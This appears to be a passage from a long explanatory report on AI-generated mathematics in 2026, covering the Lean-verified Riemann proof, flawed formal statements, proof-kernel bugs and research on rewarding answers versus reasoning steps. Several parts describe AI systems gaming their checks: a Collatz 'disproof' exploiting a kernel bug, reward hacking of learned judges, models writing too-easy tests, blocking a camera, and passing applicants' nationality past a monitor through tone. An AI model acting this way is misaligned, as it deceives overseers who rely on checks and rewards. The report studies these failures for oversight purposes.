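When the Lean community endorsed the Riemann proof, nobody could explain it from start to finish. Alpöge said in his note that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true."

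The Association for Human Mathematics, which has more than 800 members, published its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) about three hours before the endorsement. The association objected that AI companies put technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding, and that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The second objection looks weak now, unless full certainty requires more than six kernels and a hand-checked statement can provide. The first still stands, because none of the checks addresses it.

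Mathematicians had been making a related point since September, when 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, solving problems is the easily measured part of the job. The proxy worked well for a long time because a person who proved a hard theorem nearly always understood the proof and could teach it to others. Alpöge's proof is a clear case of a problem being solved without that understanding.

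In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. Duede and Davey had earlier argued that a machine-checked formal proof can give us mathematical knowledge. The two positions are compatible, since someone could know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having a proof in this richer sense. For oversight, the disagreement over what counts as a proof is mostly about a word, because a person who needs the theorem can rely on it either way.

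The usual reply is that explanation can come later. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and plans to write it up properly. In a lecture at the summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by McBurnett, Tao wanted mathematicians to put less weight on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs. He said the most valuable part of that work is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

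#### Explanations so far

The first two weeks give the reply some support. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that volunteers who tried to shrink the archive by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, whereas Sernau's rewriting removed more than 99%. His team also made a documented edition of about 300,000 lines for people to read. The compact edition compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented server.

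*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, outlines the argument. If zeta had a zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2, a certain sum over primes would rise too high somewhere. The proof shows that the sum stays low enough over long enough ranges, so there is no such zero. A known symmetry of zeta pairs any nontrivial zero left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

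The steps from the bound to the conclusion are well understood, but explanations of the bound itself, which is the hard part, are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of the rest of the argument but leaves the key arithmetic estimate unproved. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians came to hear Thorne speak about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. Four days earlier, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, had pointed out that mathematicians normally take months just to check a major proof, so two weeks is very little time to explain one.

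#### Would a record of the process help?

The lack of understanding could be a reason to audit how Claude found the proof. Tao made the best case for this a year earlier, in a debate archived in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025). He argued that people who prove a theorem also try strategies that fail and compare their ideas with earlier work, and that some of what they learn shapes how they write the proof. A machine's proof can pass every test without any of that. Tao had found the intermediate attempts of AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, in some ways more interesting than its final results, and he suggested that mathematicians share more of their exchanges with AI. Timothy Chow replied that papers have never recorded every failed approach, and that recording them all could make the mathematics harder to follow. He also thought that where an argument came from shouldn't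 matter once people have vetted it properly.

The Riemann case is a reason to ask for an explanation as a separate output. Alpöge took part throughout and still couldn't explain the result, so giving other people the log would not have been enough for them to understand it. The atlas, Rubinstein's guide and Holtz's derivation all build on the Lean proof, not on a record of Claude's search. A log might still help researchers understand why Claude tried one idea and not another, but mathematicians don't need it to accept the theorem.

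An earlier result on the zeta function shows how the two requests can be met together. Claude wrote up its findings as a paper to help people understand the result, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the findings to see how they related to previous work. According to Anthropic, Claude and another member of staff produced a Lean version in parallel to establish that the result was correct, and it passed Comparator.

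An explanation is harder to check than a proof, though. A kernel can confirm each formal step, but not whether a reader will find the argument clear or be able to use its ideas on another problem. An explanation can also misdescribe a correct proof. Mathematicians will have to judge explanations by reading them, as the nine did with the unit distance disproof.

### Who gets the credit

Credit depends on the process. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

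A finished proof doesn't show who had which idea. In his note, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a chain of constructions called theta lifts whose length grows with the square root of the range of primes under study. He says that he set the direction and that Claude outpaced him near the end. The Lean files would be equally valid if this division of credit were wrong, so anyone who wanted to check it would have to read his conversations with Claude.

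## Case record: how a machine-checked proof can still mislead

The Riemann proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests within a day, but few AI-written proofs get that much attention. In his November post on Xena, Buzzard disagreed both with people who take a Lean proof as settling the matter and with those who dismiss it because Lean has had bugs. A Lean proof is strong evidence once it has passed the four tests, but nobody had yet run all four on many of the results OpenAI had released a month earlier.

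### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Buzzard gives an example of how a statement can go wrong: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody can prove it. People discover this kind of mistake when they attempt the proof, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

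Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one of these on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number *n* from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. Karazoupis's version asks for two odd primes *p* and *q* such that

(*p* + *q*) ∸ *n* = 0,

where ∸ is Lean's subtraction for natural numbers. Since there are no negative natural numbers, this subtraction stops at zero, so 5 ∸ 3 = 2 but 3 ∸ 5 = 0. Anyone who takes it for ordinary subtraction will think the formula says that *p* + *q* equals *n*. It actually says that *p* + *q* is at most *n*, and 3 + 3 is at most *n* for every even number from 6 up. For *n* = 20, the formula gives 6 ∸ 20 = 0.

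The proof therefore gives 3 and 3 every time. It uses the standard definition of a prime, adds no axioms, and passed all six kernel checks. Karazoupis then used ordinary arithmetic to test the pair against 999,998 even numbers, and its sum matched only one of them, 6.

The kernels made no mistake here, because the theorem is true. Comparator protects against this kind of problem only if someone supplies a statement that experts have vetted, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis.

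#### OpenAI's 722 papers

The mismatches in OpenAI's October release were less deceptive. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question about commutative rings that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in itself.

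OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, not that it proved the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations. A reader who saw "Lean" next to a paper's title could still easily have assumed that its main result had been verified. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a minus-sign error had no Lean code.

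Some mismatches are smaller. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of new methods in the release, describes a counterexample to Irving Kaplansky's conjecture that, in certain algebras built from groups, *ab* = 1 always implies *ba* = 1. An existing theorem implies that the group in the counterexample is also not *sofic*, meaning roughly that it has no finite approximations. The Lean statement covers the failure of *ba* = 1 but not this consequence, so a reader interested in sofic groups must also rely on the older theorem.

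Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine that human experts need to read the Lean code to find such gaps. Authors can make this much easier with a table like the one in *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which pairs results in the paper with their Lean versions and lists the differences. One Lean definition requires at least 7 connections at each point of a graph, where the paper requires 5. According to the paper, this is harmless because every random graph it uses has more than 7.

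#### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and different groups can give the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that different groups within a certain class of infinite groups always give different algebras. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample with a Lean proof, as one of its ten solutions to long-stalled problems.

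Nielsen soon disputed it. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon in September, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found two separate ways it fails. Nielsen also formalised both objections in Lean, without errors or skipped steps, and concluded that "the conjecture remains open".

Unless Lean is inconsistent, a theorem and its negation can't both have valid proofs. So either Nielsen's formal objections don't contradict OpenAI's formal theorem, or at least one of the two sets of Lean statements doesn't mean what its author says. Someone has to read the definitions to find out which, because running more kernels on both proofs wouldn't settle it.

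*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) described the dispute as unresolved four weeks after the release. By then someone had posted an audit of how Nielsen's critique had changed between revisions, and at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples to the conjecture, from different laboratories, were circulating.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, found one of these with the help of OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft proof before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's and OpenAI's constructions use the same principle, but the groups in each pair differ in different ways. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group has elements that return to the identity after exactly four steps and the other has none. Zhou builds both groups from the same two components and changes only how one component acts on the other. A third paper, *Two non-isomorphic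 ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, posted on Anthropic's website, uses another pair.

This leaves Nielsen's conclusion very hard to defend, since the conjecture would be open only if all of these counterexamples failed. MathWorld, an online reference work, now cites OpenAI's counterexample in its entry on the conjecture. The narrower question of whether OpenAI's own argument is sound still matters because OpenAI also claims the stronger result that infinitely many different groups can share one algebra. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, found no confirmed error in the argument, but only one review in their collection covered that chapter, and Zhou's pair doesn't confirm the stronger result.

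Objections can also be mistaken. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an apparent error that a reviewer reported in another of the ten proofs, which concerned a probability of failure. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar over a symbol, changing the probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to the one in the paper, and the reviewer withdrew it in the revised review.

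### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Even when the Lean statement faithfully matches the theorem, Lean may have checked a different proof from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and the written "proof" factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while *p*(0) = 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof that compiled, even though the written argument was still wrong.

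Bastounis and colleagues' main case is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up", which, according to Scientific American, means that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points. OpenAI described the accompanying Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and found places where they differ.

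One example is a lemma about undoing a derivative, which uses the derivatives of a function *F* on a two-dimensional surface to bound the first *m* derivatives of the solution. The paper's version requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it proves less. Both proofs split *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. Undoing the derivative can magnify a wave by about |*k*|, and each extra derivative of *F* offsets one such factor. The paper's four extra derivatives leave a sum of terms like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, which is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof applies a more general lemma that leads to terms like 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴, which require one more derivative.

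Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument, and its bound depends on a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's.

The discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. The Lean proof also shows that the blow-up result doesn't need the paper's stronger lemma. But the discrepancy matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method or use the lemma in their own work, because they would be relying on a step that no kernel has checked.

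Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose, with all its ambiguities, is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. No method can therefore always work, but checks of particular passages can still be useful. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma and asked for discrepancies, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes.

Mathematicians already treat proofs that have been machine-checked differently from those that haven't. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be stretched continuously into a sphere can also be stretched into one smoothly, without creases. Only one of the disproofs has a Lean version. The other uses lasagna modules, tools that Kim Morrison helped invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré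 conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but joked that without a Lean proof, "maybe it is nonsense!" Even if the lasagna proof is wrong, the other disproof shows that the conjecture is false. Morrison has invited others and their AI systems to help formalise the lasagna proof.

### Does the code compile, and what does it assume?

Compiling a formal proof can take more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and asked Buzzard to look at it, his machine ran out of memory. He said he couldn't comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

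Rechecking proofs with outside kernels is getting harder as proofs grow. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running outside kernels won't work at that size. In principle anyone can repeat the check, but for the largest proofs only people with access to powerful machines can do it.

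The next test is whether the code proves its theorem without assuming too much. For the formal proof that Erdős was wrong about unit distances, a page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows the command that lists the proof's axioms and its output, which contains only the three standard ones. The first makes statements that imply each other equal, the second is the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same.

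Searching the files for the word "sorry", which marks a skipped step, is a poor substitute. It would miss an extra axiom, and it can raise false alarms because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the challenge files for Comparator contain "sorry" on purpose.

A clean list of axioms rules out the simplest ways to cheat, but Karazoupis's version of Goldbach would pass this test too. The list also does not protect against a fault in the kernel.

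### Do independent kernels agree?

#### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It skipped no steps, and both Lean's own kernel and nanoda, the main outside kernel, accepted it.

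The disproof was false. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean lets users define new kinds of data, and the kernel failed to check some parts of one unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and reported it on 28 July. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug could also let a false proof past Comparator.

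Nanoda did not have this bug and checked the parts that Lean's kernel skipped. But the week-old version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug, which made it wrongly allow what Kumar's file had put in the place Lean's kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

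#### Are outside kernels worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a pessimistic lesson from this. To allow outside checks, Lean stores every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case yours breaks down, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He would prefer a smaller kernel, like HOL Light's, with features such as data types built on top of it, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction.

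De Moura published contrary evidence two days later. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. He found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

This doesn't quite refute Paulson, who was asking whether an outside kernel had ever exposed a false proof that people would otherwise have believed. Selsam's AI system found those bugs by looking for them. But someone deciding whether to trust a new proof mainly wants to know whether a second kernel would stop a proof that exploits a bug in the first. That summer, nanoda would have stopped such a proof for every bug that Selsam found, and missed only the one that was paired with a bug in nanoda itself. The fault in lean4lean is a better argument for Paulson's side. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that separately written programs often fail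 on the same inputs, and programs that share a design are even more likely to.

#### Kernels with proofs of their own

The Lean developers have since added more kernels. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit one. Since October 2026, Lean has also included a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. In its paranoid mode, the command runs the six kernels that accepted the shorter Riemann proof: the official kernel, a version of it that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, and four others.

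More kernels make a shared bug less likely, but Breitner thought the real answer was a kernel proven never to accept a false theorem. He had first tried something closer to a certifying algorithm. In July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each step in set theory as it ran, so that users could trust an accepted proof without trusting the whole program. This version handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, so Breitner gave it up and looked for a way to prove a kernel correct once and for all.

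The result was con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved sound under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura, the proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some structure in set theory satisfies all of them. Nothing can satisfy a contradiction, so con-leche can't accept a proof of "False". It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

Users still have to trust that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians assume anyway, and that Lean's official kernel correctly checked the proof about con-leche. Relying on the official kernel is somewhat circular, but it would only do harm if that particular proof happened to depend on a bug in the kernel. The most practical worry is the compiler that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to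 prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof is very unlikely to pass both checkers.

### Will AI systems exploit the checker?

Kumar's disproof raised the worry that an AI system might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports that AI agents have got around weaker checks. But in December Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen one try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had only seen publicity stunts in which people made it look that way. His testimony is useful because he is close to the problem, but he would be least likely to notice an exploit that succeeded.

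Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean users need at least 48 hours to find. One expects this to happen, arguing that companies will train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained on rewards learn to cheat. The other agrees that some model will probably cheat, but thinks people will catch it faster. Code that tampers with Lean has to use a few distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. A proof that exploits the kernel also has to work when exported as plain data, which people can examine in many ways without running any of the author's code.

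The bet doesn't quite test Breitner's observation, because the pessimist could win even if an AI system exploited nothing and just made a subtle enough mistake in a definition.

### The reading that remains

With good kernels, the audit moves from the proof to the statement, the definitions behind it and the checker. Work on a kernel benefits every proof run through it, and a definition in Mathlib needs careful checking only once, after which thousands of theorems can use it. But each new theorem's statement has to be checked separately, along with any definitions it needs that Mathlib lacks.

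A formal statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The conjecture has no proof yet, so those lines only state it. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, scattered through more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Many of those 5,600 lines define the 26 *sporadic* groups, which fit no general pattern, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

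He thinks the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But this reasoning only works for mistakes that make a theorem harder to prove. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, fewer groups would need a place on the list, and the theorem would be easier to prove, as Goldbach was with 3 and 3.

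## Experiments: rewarding AI for right answers or for right steps

A kernel can check every step of a formal proof, but AI models do most of their reasoning in ordinary language. Developers who train a model to reason have to decide whether to reward its answers or its steps. Suppose the problem is "A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 18. How many rolls are left?" and the model writes:

4 × 12 = 46, so 46 − 18 = 30.

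The answer is right, since 48 − 18 = 30. But the first result is 2 too low and the second subtraction comes out 2 too high, so the errors cancel.

*Outcome supervision* trains a model on whether its final answer is right, so this solution would earn full reward and the model would become more likely to write others like it. *Process supervision* trains a model on whether each step is right, so both steps would count against the solution. If the model had instead written 48 and then 48 − 18 = 20, outcome supervision would give it no reward, while process supervision would reward the multiplication and mark the subtraction as wrong.

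Outcome labels are easy to produce, because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, 30. Step labels usually require a person or another model to read every line. They also apply only to the written steps, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they had the model write many solutions to each problem, then trained it on those that reached the right answer, regardless of the steps.

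| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| On final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On full written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two methods produced right answers about equally often, but the model trained on answers reached them through faulty reasoning more often. In one solution it worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and correctly concluded that he uses 12 every two days.

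The figures for wrong steps are rough. They range from 8% to 32% for the first model and from 5% to 18% for the second, depending on whether one rater or both had to find an error.

Uesato and colleagues also trained *reward models*, separate models that judge solutions. They trained some on 9,856 step labels, which people produced by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. They trained others only on whether the final answer was right. The judgements of this second kind matched the human step labels 85% of the time but their own training labels only 77% of the time, probably because spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

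A judge trained on outcome labels can therefore learn something about steps, but Uesato and colleagues warned that this may be true only in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear win for process supervision. The OpenAI team used versions of GPT-4, a harder problem set called MATH, and about 800,000 step labels. They trained only the judges. One fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, a judge picked the one it rated best, and a program checked that solution's final answer.

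The process-trained judge estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each would give a score of about 82%, and lowering one of those steps to 10% would reduce the score to about 8%. The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems with this judge. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% with the process-trained judge, 63.8% with the outcome-trained judge, and 61.3% by taking the most common answer.

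The two judges had been trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller judges on identical solutions, using their best process-trained judge to supply the labels. Judges trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. Those trained on labels marking only whether a whole solution was sound came second, and those trained on final-answer labels came last. Part of the advantage of step labels therefore came from rejecting right answers reached by faulty reasoning, like the baker's, and the rest came from showing where the mistakes were.

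Lightman and colleagues attributed the apparent conflict with the earlier experiment to scale, since they had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato's team. In their data, a judge trained on a few step labels did about as well as one trained on many outcome labels, and it did better as the number of step labels grew. But they never trained a model to score well with the process-trained judge, and later developers ran into trouble when they tried this.

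### DeepSeek rewards answers, then proofs

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its model, almost entirely on checkable answers. R1-Zero earned reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, regardless of what the reasoning said. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

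The reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. When training the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate.

DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models and reported three problems. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, earning high scores without reasoning better, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The company added that its failures didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

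The third problem applies to learned judges in general, including those that score only final answers. DeepSeek avoided such judges for reasoning tasks for the same reason. It needed them for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) points out that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that many theorems have no final number to check. Models trained on answers still wrote invalid proofs and often approved other invalid proofs. So DeepSeek trained a *verifier* to read a whole proof and score it 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. Human experts supplied the first scores.

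The baker's problem then recurred in the verifier, which could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. This raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by that same model, without making the scores less accurate.

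Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. They also rewarded the model for judging its own proofs accurately, because it otherwise tended to declare them correct. With heavy computation, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the model had not just learned to fool its verifier. The researchers were still supervising an output, since they wanted the proof itself, but checking it meant checking every step.

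#### Results from 2026

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to keep step-level feedback without relying on a judge that models can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) repeats the warning that models trained directly against learned step judges can exploit the judges' systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge, where possible, with a program that checks whether each step's output has the expected form. Such a check is hard to exploit, but it can pass a step that has the right form and is still wrong.

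*LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language. These labels are more reliable than human labels and avoid their cost. But the judge is still a learned model, so a proof that passes it has weaker support than one that passes a kernel.

### When outcome labels carry enough information

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that under certain conditions outcome labels are nearly as informative as step labels. In their setting, every step earns a hidden reward, and the outcome label is the sum of these rewards. Suppose an assistant makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in each case. We have records of many cases in which it decided at random, and each record shows the decisions but only a total score. If cases with a "yes" on decision 3 score one point more on average than cases with a "no", then a "yes"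 on that decision is worth one point more than a "no". With enough records, we can work out this difference for all 20 decisions and so recover the step labels.

The assumption that carries the result is *coverage*. The records must include the steps that a new strategy would take, in the situations where it would take them. They don't need to include its whole sequence of steps. That makes a large difference here, because there are about a million possible sequences of 20 decisions, while any single decision appears in half the records. The theorem says that the error in estimating a strategy's total reward is very likely to be at most a constant times

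√(*H*³ × *C* × log(|*R*|/*δ*) / *n*),

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of records, |*R*| is the number of possible reward rules under consideration, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new strategy takes some step in some situation more often than the records do. For a strategy that always answers "yes", *C* is 2. If the strategy takes a step that never appears in the records, *C* is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many records for the same guarantee, which is expensive but far better than exponential growth.

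Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. That conclusion may be premature for language models, because a model's situation normally includes everything it has written so far. Covering every situation then means covering whole sequences, and in the example *C* could rise from 2 to about a million.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the baker's solution, where both steps are wrong and would score 0 but the outcome scores 1. It is about how much data a learner needs when the outcome's score is the sum of the steps' scores. It gives no reason to think that checking answers will reveal wrong reasoning.

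Even with faithful totals, the near-equivalence has exceptions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms it under a related coverage condition but constructs other problems where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from steps.

### Approving each step in advance

Rewarding steps doesn't stop a model from using early steps to set up an undeserved reward later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the credit for later rewards. An overseer judges how useful a step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to, and the model learns only from that approval and the step's immediate reward.

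The Google DeepMind team compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

- **Writing code.** A model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. If a program should detect isosceles triangles, for instance, and every test uses an isosceles triangle, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
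- **Deciding on loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training the model passed nationality to itself through the tone of the summary. With MONA it didn't, and it did about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality.
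- **Pushing boxes.** A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With ordinary training the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With MONA it pushed in one.

The loan case shows how a process can look acceptable at every step. A Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's summary described the loan as small compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary stressed how little money she had left. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality found almost nothing to penalise in either kind of training.

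However, the monitor may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone.

MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on results. When the team approved each loan summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the tone again reflected the applicant's nationality. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

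#### Is the overseer's understanding a ceiling?

If a model learns only steps that its overseer approves, it may never learn good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. DeepSeek left R1-Zero's reasoning free for a similar reason, suspecting that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back.

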